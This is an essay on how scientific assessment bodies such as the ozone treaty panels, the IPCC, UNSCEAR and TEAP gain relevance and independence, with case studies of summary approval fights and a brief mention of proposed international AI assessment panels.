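Relevance also differs from media attention. On 4 November 2026 NOAA (2026), the US government's ocean and atmosphere agency, reported that the year's Antarctic ozone hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring. That makes a good headline, but the cause was unusual weather, which no government can change. In the same week the parties to the Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty, met in Kigali, where their experts told them that the air holds more HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas, than countries'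 emission reports can explain. The parties control HFC-23, so they could act on this finding even though it is much less newsworthy. According to the Ozone Secretariat, they adopted a decision that encourages countries to share their measurements and asks the scientific panel for more analysis.

How a body becomes relevant depends on how officials make decisions. Clark and colleagues contrast two models. In the "rational actor" model, policymakers know what they have to decide, put a clear question to scientists and choose once they have the answer. In the "muddling through" model, they are short of time, settle for what is good enough, and act only when a problem, a workable solution and favourable circumstances coincide. A body serving rational actors needs only to answer their question, but one serving officials who muddle through also needs either lucky timing or a recent report always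 at hand. Under the Montreal Protocol, experts have a standing question and a regular date for answering it.

### A treaty with assessment built in

Article 6 of the Protocol requires a review every four years, starting in 1990. At least a year before each review, the parties must convene expert panels, which then have a year to report. The experts know who will read their work and roughly when, and that those readers will have to decide whether the current limits are tight enough.

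If the limits are too loose, the parties can change them quickly through an adjustment under Article 2. A government circulates a proposal at least six months before a meeting of the parties. The parties seek consensus, and if they cannot reach it, they may adopt the proposal with two-thirds of those voting, including a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. So far they have adopted every adjustment by consensus. An adjustment binds every party and takes effect six months after the UN formally notifies governments, without ratification by parliaments.

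The procedure works only for chemicals already on the treaty's list. Adding a chemical takes an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. In 2016, for example, the parties agreed in Kigali on an amendment to cut hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which had replaced the ozone-destroying chemicals but warm the climate. WMO counts 164 ratifications of that amendment, while every country has ratified the Protocol.

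### From a hypothesis to a phase-out

In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, drift up unchanged into the stratosphere. There, ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine, and a single chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. Nobody had yet observed any loss of ozone.

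The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, but further controls stalled, partly because estimates of ozone loss kept changing. Committees of the US National Academy of Sciences put the eventual loss at about 7% in 1976, 16.5% in 1979, 5 to 9% in 1982 and 2 to 4% in 1984. Experts in other countries also published reports, so a government or a company could quote whichever it liked.

NASA, the WMO, UNEP and several other agencies jointly sponsored *Atmospheric Ozone 1985*, an assessment by about 150 scientists from 11 countries. It found that the concentrations of the two main CFCs in the air had nearly doubled in a decade, and estimated that emissions at the 1980 rate would eventually destroy about 9% of the ozone layer. Edward Parson, who wrote a history of the ozone negotiations, gives the assessment much of the credit for getting the talks moving, because it replaced the competing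 national reports.

Meanwhile, in May 1985, three British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station was down by about a third. No model had predicted this. Researchers were still arguing about the cause in 1987, so the negotiators largely left the ozone hole out of their discussions, though it probably increased public pressure on them. On 16 September 1987 they agreed to freeze consumption of five CFCs at 1986 levels from mid-1989, then cut it by 20% from mid-1993 and by 50% from mid-1998. Developing countries got ten more years.

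The strongest evidence came just after the signing. Measurements from aircraft flying into the hole from Chile that August and September had shown that ozone was low wherever a reactive form of chlorine was high. In March 1988, the Ozone Trends Panel, a group of more than 100 scientists convened mainly by NASA, reported that CFCs were the main cause of the hole. It also found that ozone over the northern middle latitudes, where most people in rich countries live, had fallen by 1.7 to 3% between 1969 and 1986. The cuts agreed in Montreal would only slow the build-up of chlorine.

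Governments could respond without a new treaty. The first Article 6 panels reported in 1989, and in London in June 1990 the parties replaced the 50% cut in CFCs with a complete phase-out by 2000. This change was an adjustment and took effect in March 1991. At the same meeting, the parties added two widely used solvents to the list of controlled substances, which required an amendment that did not come into force until August 1992. Three months later, in Copenhagen, they moved the CFC deadline for developed countries from 2000 to 1996.

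### What the ozone panel reports now

The latest complete assessment, from 2022, projects that if current policies continue, ozone will return to its 1980 level by around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that ozone-destroying substances over Antarctica have fallen about a third of the way back to their level before the hole appeared. The 2022 panel also estimated that the Kigali cuts would avoid 0.3 to 0.5 °C of warming by 2100, according to the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026).

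According to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion*, the executive summary of the 2026 edition is out and the full report will follow at the end of the year. The report covers the usual chemicals and also stratospheric aerosol injection, which would cool the planet by spraying reflective particles high into the air. The parties have no existing limits on this to adjust, so the panel is covering it ahead of any decision they might make.

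Recovery has also become slower than the panel once expected. University of Maryland's *High Emissions from Feedstocks and Aged Equipment are Delaying Ozone Recovery* compares two editions' estimates of when chlorine and bromine in the stratosphere will fall back to their level before 1980. The estimate was 2049 in the 2006 edition and 2066 in the 2022 edition. Part of the change came from better modelling, and part came from leaks from old equipment and from feedstocks, which are controlled chemicals that factories turn into other products. The treaty exempts feedstocks, and Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, note that this exemption rested on an assumption that only 0.5% of the amount produced would escape.

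Here the panel had a relevant finding, an audience with the power to act on it and a meeting every year. Yet Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025) records that the parties postponed their decision on feedstocks. A year later in Kigali they also failed to agree on new stations to measure controlled gases in poorly covered regions, even though they accepted that the gaps mattered. Tying a finding closely to a decision ensures that governments discuss it, but they can still put off acting on it.

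### Did science drive the treaty, or did substitutes?

A rival explanation for the Protocol's success is that giving up CFCs was cheap, and profitable for the companies that would sell the replacements. This explanation has considerable merit. The 1978 American ban covered spray cans, for which cheap propellants already existed, while refrigerators continued to use CFCs. In 1986 DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, said it could have substitutes in about five years if regulation made them worth selling. American companies that expected controls at home also preferred a treaty that would bind their European competitors, and some European officials suspected that this was the real reason for Washington's enthusiasm.

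The timing fits this account less well. European companies could buy the same cheap propellants, yet most European governments did not ban CFC sprays, so something besides price must explain why the United States did. DuPont's change of mind is even harder to explain by price. On 4 March 1988 its chairman told US senators that the evidence did not call for dramatic cuts. The Ozone Trends Panel reported on 15 March, and on 24 March DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs. Substitutes had not become cheaper in those twenty days. Even if the company was waiting for a good excuse, it needed the panel to provide one.

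Interests and science are also hard to separate in this case. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the Protocol would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring benefits of more than $3 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. Self-interest would be enough reason to accept those terms, but the government knew of this interest only through scientists' estimates of ozone loss.

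The availability of substitutes explains how far the cuts went better than it explains their timing. In 1989 the Protocol's technology panel advised that industry could do without nearly all CFCs by 2000, and the parties then chose 2000 as the deadline. Where good substitutes are lacking, use continues. Aircraft, for example, still carry a halon to put out fires. So the science probably had most effect on whether and when governments acted, while the available technology had most effect on how much they could promise. If that is right, a founder who copied Article 6 into a treaty on something much harder to replace should expect slower results.

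### What the IPCC changed in the climate treaties

The 1992 climate convention has a much looser tie to its assessors. It names the IPCC only in a passage on interim arrangements and takes its formal scientific advice from a committee of government delegates. An IPCC report does not oblige anyone to reconsider a limit.

The IPCC's first assessment, in 1990, helped persuade governments to negotiate a climate convention, as the diplomat Jean Ripert later testified, but it had much less effect on what they promised in it. The panel had calculated that holding carbon dioxide at its 1990 concentration would require an immediate cut in emissions of more than 60%. In the convention, rich countries agreed only to aim to return their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000. The convention's objective is to prevent "dangerous" interference with the climate, but governments set no numerical threshold for "dangerous".

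They did so later, and the IPCC's part was complicated. By 2010 most governments had accepted a limit of 2 °C, while small island states wanted 1.5 °C. Between 2013 and 2015 delegates held discussions with scientists, including many IPCC authors. The final report from these discussions rejected the idea that warming of up to 2 °C was safe. It called that limit a "defence line" that governments should push as low as they could, though it said the science on 1.5 °C was less robust. In Paris that December, governments agreed to hold warming "well below" 2 °C and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5 °C.

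They asked the IPCC for a report on 1.5 °C only at that point. Science helped justify a tighter goal, but the 1.5 °C figure came from the islands' diplomacy, and the IPCC published its full assessment of it three years after the decision.

That report, published in 2018, was highly relevant because governments had requested it to address a goal they had just adopted. It concluded that meeting the goal would require carbon dioxide emissions to fall by about 45% from 2010 levels by 2030 and reach net zero around 2050. At the climate conference that December, the United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait refused to "welcome" the report. Three years later, in Glasgow, governments included both the 45% cut and the mid-century date for net zero in their joint decision. But each country still sets its own target under the Paris Agreement, and together the targets fell far short of a 45% cut.

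The missing Article 6 does not fully explain this, because the climate convention contains a similar clause, and a review clause works only while the parties are willing to use it. The convention required the parties to review the adequacy of rich countries' commitments in the light of the best available science, first in 1995, again by the end of 1998 and regularly after that. The 1995 review found the commitments inadequate and led to the Kyoto Protocol. In 1998 governments could not agree on the second review, and for decades afterwards they carried the item from one conference agenda to the next without dealing with it.

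The results have been very different. The head of the Ozone Secretariat says that countries have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances. Carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels, by contrast, are more than 60% higher than in 1990. Most of that difference is surely because whole economies run on fossil fuels. The ozone treaty has even done a great deal for the climate, because CFCs are strong greenhouse gases. IISD, which publishes the *Earth Negotiations Bulletin*, cites an estimate that the treaty's original measures will avert up to 1 °C of warming by 2050.

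### Too early or too late

Arriving in time is especially hard with a new technology. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, wrote in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980): "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the need is obvious, people have built factories, habits and jobs around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. This is now known as the Collingridge dilemma.

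CFCs seem a good example. When chemists developed them as refrigerants around 1930, they looked like a great improvement on poisonous or flammable gases, and nobody had reason to think about the stratosphere. Switching to something else would have been easy then. When Molina and Rowland identified the danger more than forty years later, CFCs were in kitchens all over the world, and some of the gas already in the air would stay there for a century.

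The case also shows that the dilemma has limits. Molina and Rowland worked out the danger before anyone had measured any damage, so experts can sometimes foresee a need for change. Once governments had set a deadline, developed countries gave up most uses of CFCs within about ten years. Some mature technologies are much harder to change than others, and experts can study that difficulty too.

Collingridge did not expect better forecasting to solve the problem, so he advised people to make decisions they could easily correct and to watch for signs that they had been wrong. The ozone negotiators did much the same when they agreed to a 50% cut on incomplete evidence and gave themselves an easy way to revise it. This meant they did not have to choose between waiting for certainty and demanding a complete phase-out that few governments would have signed in 1987.

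A body that assesses a young technology will rarely have good evidence on long-term effects. Its reports can still be useful if they tell governments which commitments would be hard to undo and what to start measuring now so that harm shows up early. It also has to prevent readers from mistaking a lack of evidence for reassurance. The US academy's estimate of ozone loss was at its lowest in 1984, a year before the British team announced the ozone hole.

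Artificial intelligence raises the same problem. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) proposed an intergovernmental Commission on Frontier AI that would resemble bodies such as the ozone treaty's scientific panel. They warned that there was little research on advanced AI for it to assess, and that it would have to resist attempts to politicise its work. The ozone panels had an easier start because by 1989 their members had fifteen years of research on one well-defined chemical mechanism.

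### Speed and review

Careful assessment takes time even when it starts at the right moment, as NOAA's timetable for the 2026 ozone assessment shows. Authors delivered rough drafts in April 2025. Outside experts reviewed the next draft that autumn and another from late April 2026. The report could cite only papers that journals had accepted by 1 June 2026. In July, the authors met in Geneva for five days to settle the executive summary. The full report is due on 31 December, when its newest evidence will be seven months old.

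After a report is published, its evidence keeps ageing until the next edition. If the newest evidence is *d* months old at publication and a new edition appears every *T* months, that evidence will be *d* + *T*/2 months old on average over the report's life, and *d* + *T* months old just before the next edition. The IPCC's 2021 volume on physical science covered research up to 31 January that year and came out nearly eight years after the previous one.

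| Report | Lag at publication | Time between editions | Average age of newest evidence | Age just before the next edition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC volume on physical science | 6 months | 8 years | 4.5 years | 8.5 years |
| Ozone assessment | 7 months | 4 years | 2.6 years | 4.6 years |
| Yearly report with the same lag as the ozone assessment | 7 months | 1 year | 1.1 years | 1.6 years |

Review causes less of the delay than the gap between reports does. Halving the ozone panel's seven-month review would make its evidence about three and a half months more recent, while publishing every two years instead of every four would make it a year more recent on average. But publishing that often would require the same volunteers to write twice as many reports.

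A body can also time its reports to a particular decision. The first global stocktake, the Paris Agreement's five-yearly review of progress, ended in December 2023, almost three years after the cut-off for research considered in the IPCC's physical-science volume. Carbon Brief reported that by October 2026 governments had failed six times to agree whether the next reports should be ready for the second stocktake in 2028.

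Shorter formats are faster, but each leaves something out, and a yearly bulletin leaves out the long-term trend. On 11 September 2026, WMO (2026) described the 2025 ozone hole as one of the least severe in over two decades. A week later the 2026 hole reached 27.1 million square kilometres, about 90% of the largest area ever observed. Someone who read only the bulletin might have thought the problem was nearly over, or, after reading only the news in November, that the treaty was failing. Both years' holes reflected the weather as well as the slow decline in chlorine, and separating the two effects takes many years of data.

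WMO's *Ozone Assessment Panel Meeting* explains that the panel's co-chairs bring new scientific issues to the parties' meetings without waiting for the next full report. The update on HFC-23 reached the parties this way. A note like this suits a narrow question with an obvious audience, but because each note covers a single question, governments could not tell from a series of them which problem most deserved their attention.

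Checking less is riskier. In the mid-1980s, a NASA scientist's satellite readings seemed to show ozone falling by about 1% a year worldwide. The Ozone Trends Panel spent more than a year comparing them with measurements from the ground, and found that part of the instrument had deteriorated in space and exaggerated the loss. A quick bulletin could easily have included the larger figure, and CFC makers would have used the correction to their advantage.

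The Trends Panel also saved time by releasing its summary in March 1988, long before the full report. The ozone panel does something similar today. Its 2026 timetable schedules the executive summary for September, in time for the parties' meeting in November, and the chapters for the end of December. For about three months, however, nobody outside the process can check the summary against the finished chapters.

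## Independence from governments

The ozone panel and the IPCC both report to governments. The ozone panel's authors agree on their summary among themselves, but governments must approve the IPCC's summary sentence by sentence.

A body is independent of governments if it can choose, judge and publish evidence without an interested state being able to change the result. States can interfere with its questions, its people, its wording and the release of its reports. A body can be free of one kind of interference and still be subject to the others.

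| Body | Questions | People | Wording | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Governments approve the outline of each report | Governments elect the bureau and nominate authors | Governments approve the summary, but not the chapters | Governments set the schedule, and must approve the summary before it comes out |
| Ozone panels | The treaty and its parties set them | Parties endorse the co-chairs, who recruit authors | No government approval | The treaty sets the timing |
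| UNSCEAR | The General Assembly set the mandate | Each member state picks its own scientists | Those scientists agree the text | The General Assembly receives the report but does not approve it |
| UN AI Panel | The General Assembly set the mandate | The General Assembly appoints the experts | No government approval | The General Assembly requires a yearly report |

Before the IPCC's final stage, governments have already settled the outline and elected the people who choose the authors. *What Can Be Learned from Experience with Scientific Advisory Committees* is therefore too generous in describing the process as scientifically independent except at that stage. Aberystwyth University (2024) points out that the early decisions are just as political as the final stage, though the politics rarely become public. One exception was when WikiLeaks revealed American manoeuvring to get a US candidate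 elected as a co-chair for the fifth assessment.

Some governments want more control over which questions the IPCC examines and who writes its reports. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–27 March 2026* (2026) records that Saudi Arabia, supported by India, asked Working Group I to delete an account of a workshop on tipping points, the thresholds beyond which part of the climate system changes abruptly. Saudi Arabia said that governments had never approved the workshop. The IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, replied that expert meetings don't need their approval. At the same session, Russia complained that the selection of authors for the seventh assessment had been unfair to it. Governments also control the release of IPCC reports, and Carbon Brief reported that in December 2026 they again left the dates of the seventh assessment open.

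Negotiators also disagreed about how much influence governments should have over the UN AI Panel. Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN talks on AI, describes the dispute in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The bloc wanted governments to have a larger role in nominating experts and a limited way to guide the panel's administration. Richer countries opposed any channel for government influence, and the panel has no plenary.

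### How summaries change

The best measurements of how line-by-line approval changes a text come from *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (Mach, Freeman and colleagues, 2016). For each of the eight summaries in the fourth and fifth assessments, it compares the draft that governments received for comment with the version they approved. All eight grew, by 17% to 53%. In the fifth assessment, the average length rose from 8,309 words to 10,518.

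For the 2014 summary on impacts and adaptation, Mach and colleagues also had an intermediate draft, which its authors had revised in response to governments' written comments before the plenary met. With this draft, they could tell that 598 of the 886 changes were made before the session and 288 during it. They then assigned each change up to two purposes from a list of eleven.

| Purpose | Share before the plenary | Share during the plenary |
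|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 20% | 13% |
| Scientific rigour | 18% | 10% |
| Explanation | 12% | 14% |
| Emphasis and balance | 12% | 17% |
| Fuller range of examples | 8% | 15% |
| Policy relevance | 6% | 15% |

On these figures, delegates in the room mostly ask for more examples, more relevance to policy and a different emphasis. However, the researchers were classifying changes to a summary they had helped to produce. One of them, Christopher Field, had co-chaired the working group, and he called the approval process "a little jewel" in Inside Climate News' *Do IPCC Reports Communicate Effectively?* The study's eleven categories of purpose also did not include political advantage. A delegate who wants a weaker sentence will usually ask for better balance, and the study would count the change as balance. The study also gives the loss of a whole finding no more weight than a small rewording.

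Mach and colleagues also divided the number of words deleted from each summary by the number added. The ratio was between 0.07 and 0.17 for six of the eight summaries, but 0.47 for the 2007 summary on impacts and 0.33 for the 2014 summary on cutting emissions. Both had unusually tense approval sessions. They concede that such extensive deletion may distort a summary's content.

### Berlin, April 2014

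Delegates from 107 governments met in Berlin to approve the 2014 summary on cutting emissions. The draft sorted countries into the World Bank's four income groups and showed how each group's emissions had changed. The authors said income was the most important determinant of emissions among the indicators they had assessed, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–12 April 2014* (2014). They had chosen four groups to keep the countries in each as similar as possible.

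The figures mattered because governments planned to agree a new climate treaty in Paris the following year. *IPCC authors discuss how science meets politics in the latest summary* (Pidcock, 2014) explains that emissions from rich countries had begun to level off in the previous decade, while emissions from upper-middle-income countries had grown rapidly. A chart of this could suggest that upper-middle-income countries should now do more to cut emissions.

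David Victor, one of the report's authors, said the countries that objected included Brazil, China, Malaysia and Saudi Arabia (Howard, 2014, *Data Deleted From UN Climate Report Highlight Controversies*). Opponents argued that a country's income at one date does not reflect its past emissions, and that a bank's categories had no place in a climate report. A contact group met over three days. The authors' offer on the last day, to keep roughly the same four groups but use the word "income" only in a footnote, also failed.

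On Friday evening Ottmar Edenhofer, a co-chair of the working group, told the plenary that there was no consensus, and delegates agreed to delete three figures and part of a fourth, including one that grouped emissions by region. They then deleted the accompanying paragraphs because they could not agree on what to call the groups. One country asked to add references to the chapters, which were unchanged and still contained the missing material. China, India, Saudi Arabia and others objected, and delegates also removed two references that were already in the draft.

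A figure comparing the emissions produced within countries with the emissions caused by what their people consume was dropped along with the income groups, and many delegates were sorry to lose it. The Third Pole noted that rich countries, including the United States, had objections of their own. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist and coordinating lead author, complained that governments had cut almost 75% of a section on international cooperation because they would accept only text that made none of them uncomfortable. Mach and colleagues put the cut at 66%, from 677 words to 233.

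Some disputes in Berlin ended better, with the main findings kept. The draft said that burning fossil fuels had caused 80% of the growth in emissions from 2000 to 2010. Saudi Arabia wanted to cover the period since 1970 and drop the words "fossil fuels". The final version says that fossil fuels and industrial processes contributed about 78% of the increase since 1970 and a similar share after 2000. Several developing countries also wanted to delete the finding that keeping warming below 2 °C would mean cutting emissions by 40 to 70% by 2050, but it stayed.

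### Three readings in *Science*

In July 2014 the journal *Science* published three articles by researchers who had helped write the report. Victor and his colleagues argued that a few countries had blocked findings that many scientists considered robust. Victor told Howard that he would like a firmer separation between diplomats and scientists but could not imagine governments agreeing to one. He advised people to look to national assessments for more on controversial subjects.

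Navroz Dubash, Marc Fleurbaey and Sivan Kartha disagreed. According to the Stockholm Environment Institute's account of their article, they thought complaints about government overreach rested on a "misleadingly simple interpretation", and that shielding the summary from governments would make it less relevant to policy. They wanted authors and officials to talk more and earlier. Victor replied that this would not have helped, since almost none of the 38,000 review comments gave any sign of the dispute that followed.

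Edenhofer and Jan Minx took a position between the two. Edenhofer denied that the document had become a summary *by* policymakers, according to the Potsdam Institute's *IPCC Co-Chair calls for re-thinking of policy assessments*. He and Minx thought facts and values were entangled in this subject, and that future reports should show how a policy question looks from different viewpoints.

Dubash and his colleagues are right that how data is presented can have political implications even if every number is correct. Sorting countries by their total emissions since 1850 would have drawn attention to Britain and the United States, while sorting them by income drew attention to China. A delegation could fairly object to seeing only one of these, but the solution is to add the other chart. A wish for balance can't justify removing references that pointed readers to the evidence.

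### Approval in the sixth assessment

Governments were still arguing over fossil fuels in the next cycle. In October 2018 Saudi Arabia delayed the summary of the 1.5 °C report over a passage on the need for sharp reductions in fossil fuel use. A participant told NDTV that the Saudi delegation gave way when its objection was about to be recorded in a footnote.

Saudi Arabia did better in April 2022, when governments approved the summary on cutting emissions after a 40-hour session over the final weekend. Climate Home News' *Saudi Arabia dilutes fossil fuel phase out language with techno fixes* reports that Saudi Arabia secured repeated references to carbon capture and storage, which would let countries use coal, oil and gas for longer. The summary still said that fossil fuel use had to fall substantially. But The New Republic found the full report much starker, and said a reader would struggle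 to find direct language in the summary about phasing out fossil fuels.

The synthesis report of March 2023 went through similar bargaining. Millan and Roston's *How China, US, Norway Played Down a Critical UN Climate Document* lists China, the United States, Saudi Arabia and Norway among the countries that significantly altered the text, and describes countries trading concessions with no delegates from Africa or South America in the room. European governments wanted a sentence saying that solar and wind power were now cheaper than fossil fuels in many regions. Climate Home News' *Governments battle over carbon removal and renewables in IPCC report* recounts that Germany called the sentence of "paramount" importance and Saudi Arabia strongly opposed it. The published summary gives the 85% fall in the cost of solar power over nine years, but says only that keeping high-emission systems "may"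 cost more than replacing them in some regions and sectors.

These cases show that government approval can weaken important findings in a summary, but not how often this happens, because reporters tend to cover the disputes.

### Can a government disown what it approved?

Defenders of approval argue that a government that has agreed to every line cannot later disown the report. This assumes that negotiating the text teaches a government the science, that the government would face consequences for going back on its agreement, and that the resulting commitment is worth the concessions needed to get it.

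Negotiating probably teaches the officials who attend, as the diplomat Jean Ripert testified about the early IPCC. It is less clear whether the knowledge spreads further. *Publics and UK parliamentarians underestimate the urgency* found that British members of parliament thought the world had longer to halt the rise in emissions than the IPCC had reported, even though their government had approved the sentence that gave the date.

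Approving a report does not strictly prevent governments from disowning it. In Berlin, Saudi Arabia entered reservations about the report's country groupings as soon as the panel had accepted the summary, according to the IPCC record of the meeting. In December 2018, four governments refused to "welcome" the 1.5 °C report, two months after the IPCC had approved its summary by consensus. In July 2025, the US Department of Energy published a review by five handpicked researchers that disputed much of what earlier American delegations had agreed to.

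The weaker claim that disowning an approved report is awkward still holds. The Saudi delegation's retreat in 2018 suggests that it did not want its dissent formally recorded. Approval also lets other countries quote the report back to a government that changes its mind, even if that government ignores them.

There is some evidence that agreeing on a text helps governments in later negotiations. *Scientific Consensus and International Climate Cooperation* (Hai 2021), a draft paper, found that pairs of countries that had taken opposite sides over an IPCC sentence and then compromised were more likely than before to agree with each other in the climate talks, although the effect faded. A general improvement in relations between the two governments could explain both the compromise and the later agreement. Governments can also make commitments without approving a text. The parties to the Montreal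 Protocol have repeatedly tightened their controls on the basis of reports whose wording they never negotiated.

### Do interested states weaken the text?

Critics reply that states defend their interests when they negotiate the science. They argue that because states must reach consensus, those with the most at stake can block what they dislike, which leaves readers with a weaker summary than the evidence supports.

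The evidence about governments' motives is strong. Hai (2025), in *The Global Politics of Scientific Consensus*, used records of IPCC sessions to estimate countries' positions on scientific statements, and found that countries try to influence the text in line with their bargaining positions in the climate talks. In the 2021 draft, large polluters favoured statements about the cost of cutting emissions, while the most vulnerable countries stressed the cost of warming. Governments therefore push the text in different directions, but their influences do not necessarily cancel out.

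Consensus gives every state a veto. The authors can also refuse a sentence that contradicts their chapters, but they can't force governments to keep a true one. An approved summary should therefore be reliable in what it says, but its omissions are a much less reliable guide to what the scientists found. If it doesn't mention income groups or a phase-out of coal, the scientists may still have addressed them.

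How much a summary loses depends partly on the strength of the evidence. Hai's draft found that authors were more likely to adjust a statement to satisfy opposing states when the science behind it was uncertain. The carbon budget, the total amount of carbon dioxide the world can emit for a given level of warming, is an example of a well-supported finding that survived. China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil opposed references to it in 2013, and it was the last part of that summary to be approved. According to *Changing climate change*, the authors had expected this and prepared their chapter accordingly. By Mach and colleagues' count, the text on cumulative emissions grew from 145 words to 275. A body that assesses a young field will have fewer findings as solid as this, so line-by-line approval would probably weaken its summaries more.

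Omissions do the most harm to people who read only the summary. A philosopher who helped write the 2014 report advised readers of The Philosophers' Magazine (2014) that the longer technical summary, which governments do not negotiate, is fuller and more reliable. Public records of who asked for what would also help. At the March 2026 session, Germany and France wanted the minutes to identify the countries that had spoken, while Saudi Arabia and India opposed changing them. The panel put off approving the minutes of three sessions.

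Government approval seems worth its drawbacks when governments would otherwise ignore a report and readers can easily find what it left out. In Berlin, governments chose not to make the omitted material easy to find.

### The radiation committee

State control does not always destroy a body's scientific standing, as UNSCEAR shows. In March 1954, an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific showered a Japanese fishing boat with radioactive fallout, and one of the crew later died. India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to testing. The General Assembly created UNSCEAR in December 1955, while the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain were still testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere.

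*United Nations Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation*, from Belarus's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists all three among the committee's 15 original members. The first American representative, Shields Warren, had run the biology and medicine division of the US Atomic Energy Commission, which made the country's nuclear weapons. States still fully control who sits on the committee, since each of the 31 member states appoints its own experts.

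The committee has nevertheless kept its standing with governments for seventy years. IRPA's *UNSCEAR*, a page by the international association of radiation protection professionals, says that governments worldwide rely on the committee's estimates when they set safety standards. The International Atomic Energy Agency reports that one of its officials credited the committee's early reports as the scientific foundation for the treaties against atmospheric tests, but he was speaking at the committee's fiftieth anniversary, where praise is expected. The use of its estimates in safety standards is better evidence, because regulators have to defend those standards.

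A narrow mandate was probably the committee's best protection. The UN Information Service Vienna explains that the committee assesses only levels of radiation and their effects, and leaves the benefits of nuclear technology and the rules for protection to other bodies. The Soviet Union wanted the first report, in 1958, to conclude that nuclear tests should stop at once, but most members refused because they thought this went beyond their task. The report did say that ending contamination from tests would benefit human health. Scientists could not then settle whether very small doses are dangerous, so the report gave separate estimates of the harm for each possibility, and members with different views did not have to agree on a single number.

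Rivalry among the committee's members probably helped as well. If American scientists had understated the fallout, Soviet ones would have had good reason to object, and any country with a laboratory could measure it in its own rain and milk. Nobody could check a judgement about fair shares of emissions in that way. The committee also attracts little attention, which makes it less tempting to lobby. UN News' *UN committee that seeks to make world safe from radiation* reports that Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, joked about its obscurity at the anniversary.

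One case can't show which of these mattered most. Comparing the IPCC's summaries gives a partial check on the mandate's effect, since all go through the same approval procedure. Governments deleted little from the two physical science summaries that Mach and colleagues studied, with ratios of 0.07 and 0.13. But the 2007 summary on cutting emissions also had a low ratio (0.11), so a subject close to policy doesn't always lead to heavy cuts.

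UNSCEAR also has critics, some of whom argue that governments set it up to delay the test ban that activists wanted, since a committee could study fallout while testing continued. The ban on atmospheric tests came in 1963, five years after UNSCEAR's first report. The reports could be accurate even if the critics are right about the governments' motives.

A more practical complaint is about membership. Ukraine, where the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986, was only an observer for years, and it told a United Nations meeting that this limited what it could contribute. The General Assembly did not invite Ukraine and Belarus to join until 2011.

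The most serious criticism of UNSCEAR is that it is too close to states with nuclear industries and to the IAEA, which promotes nuclear power. After the 2011 Fukushima accident, the committee reported that it expected no discernible increase in cancer among the public. International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War, a campaign group, accused it of relying on data and assumptions that made the doses look too low. The group also objected that an increase too small to detect statistically could still mean deaths. The committee's wording allows for this, but many readers will take "no discernible increase" to mean no increase at all. UNSCEAR therefore has great authority with the regulators who use its numbers, but much less with people who distrust the governments that appoint its members.

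## Independence from the industry being assessed

UNSCEAR's critics distrust the nuclear industry as well as the governments that appoint the committee's members. Many assessment bodies face the same difficulty, because the people who know a technology best often work for companies that profit from it. Including these people gives a body knowledge it would otherwise lack, but may make others trust it less.

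Ties to industry risk biasing an assessment. In 1998 Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero examined 106 review articles on whether passive smoking harms health. Of the 31 whose authors had ties to the tobacco industry, 29 concluded that it does not, compared with 10 of the other 75. But sometimes only the industry has the facts. In 2024 the ozone treaty's technology panel reported on some short-lived chemicals that the treaty does not control. Countries don't have to report their production of these chemicals, so the panel relied partly on industry experts, according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat.

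### Company engineers on an ozone panel

The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP) advises the parties to the Montreal Protocol on what can replace ozone-destroying chemicals. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat dates it to 1990, when separate technical and economic panels merged. TEAP works through committees on particular uses, such as refrigeration, foams and firefighting. Many committee members are engineers at companies that make or use the chemicals, and others are officials and academics. The committees judge which uses could switch to something else and how soon, but not how much protection the ozone layer needs. The parties decide what to do in response.

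In the 1980s, for example, electronics manufacturers cleaned solder residue off circuit boards with a solvent called CFC-113, and many thought they could not do without it. Engineers from firms such as AT&T and Northern Telecom tested alternatives, including water, a cleaner made from orange peel, and a way of soldering that left so little residue that the boards needed no cleaning. They shared the results with other companies, including competitors.

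Edward Parson, in his history of the ozone negotiations, argues that TEAP and its committees sped up the phase-out because their members solved technical problems together while assessing them. When a committee reported that a cut was feasible, the parties could adopt it, which guaranteed a market for substitutes and encouraged companies to develop more of them. The next report could then support a deeper cut. In 1991 TEAP thought developed countries could give up nearly all CFCs between 1995 and 1997, and the parties brought forward the deadline they had set after the 1989 report.

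The dates fit Parson's argument but can't prove it. Companies facing a phase-out would have looked for substitutes anyway, and the United States gave them another reason in 1990 when it began to tax CFCs. The panel most plausibly helped by spreading solutions, so that a small manufacturer didn't have to rediscover what AT&T already knew.

Several conditions made it safer to rely on company engineers. The companies had different interests. An electronics firm, for example, wanted a cheap way to clean its circuit boards and had no reason to protect DuPont's solvent sales. Other members could check many of the claims, and anyone who said that a board needed CFC-113 would look foolish once another factory had managed without it. Members also knew one another's employers. Parson adds that the committees kept to narrow technical questions and that companies learned something useful by taking part.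 The parties had also already committed to cuts, so a company that stalled risked falling behind its competitors.

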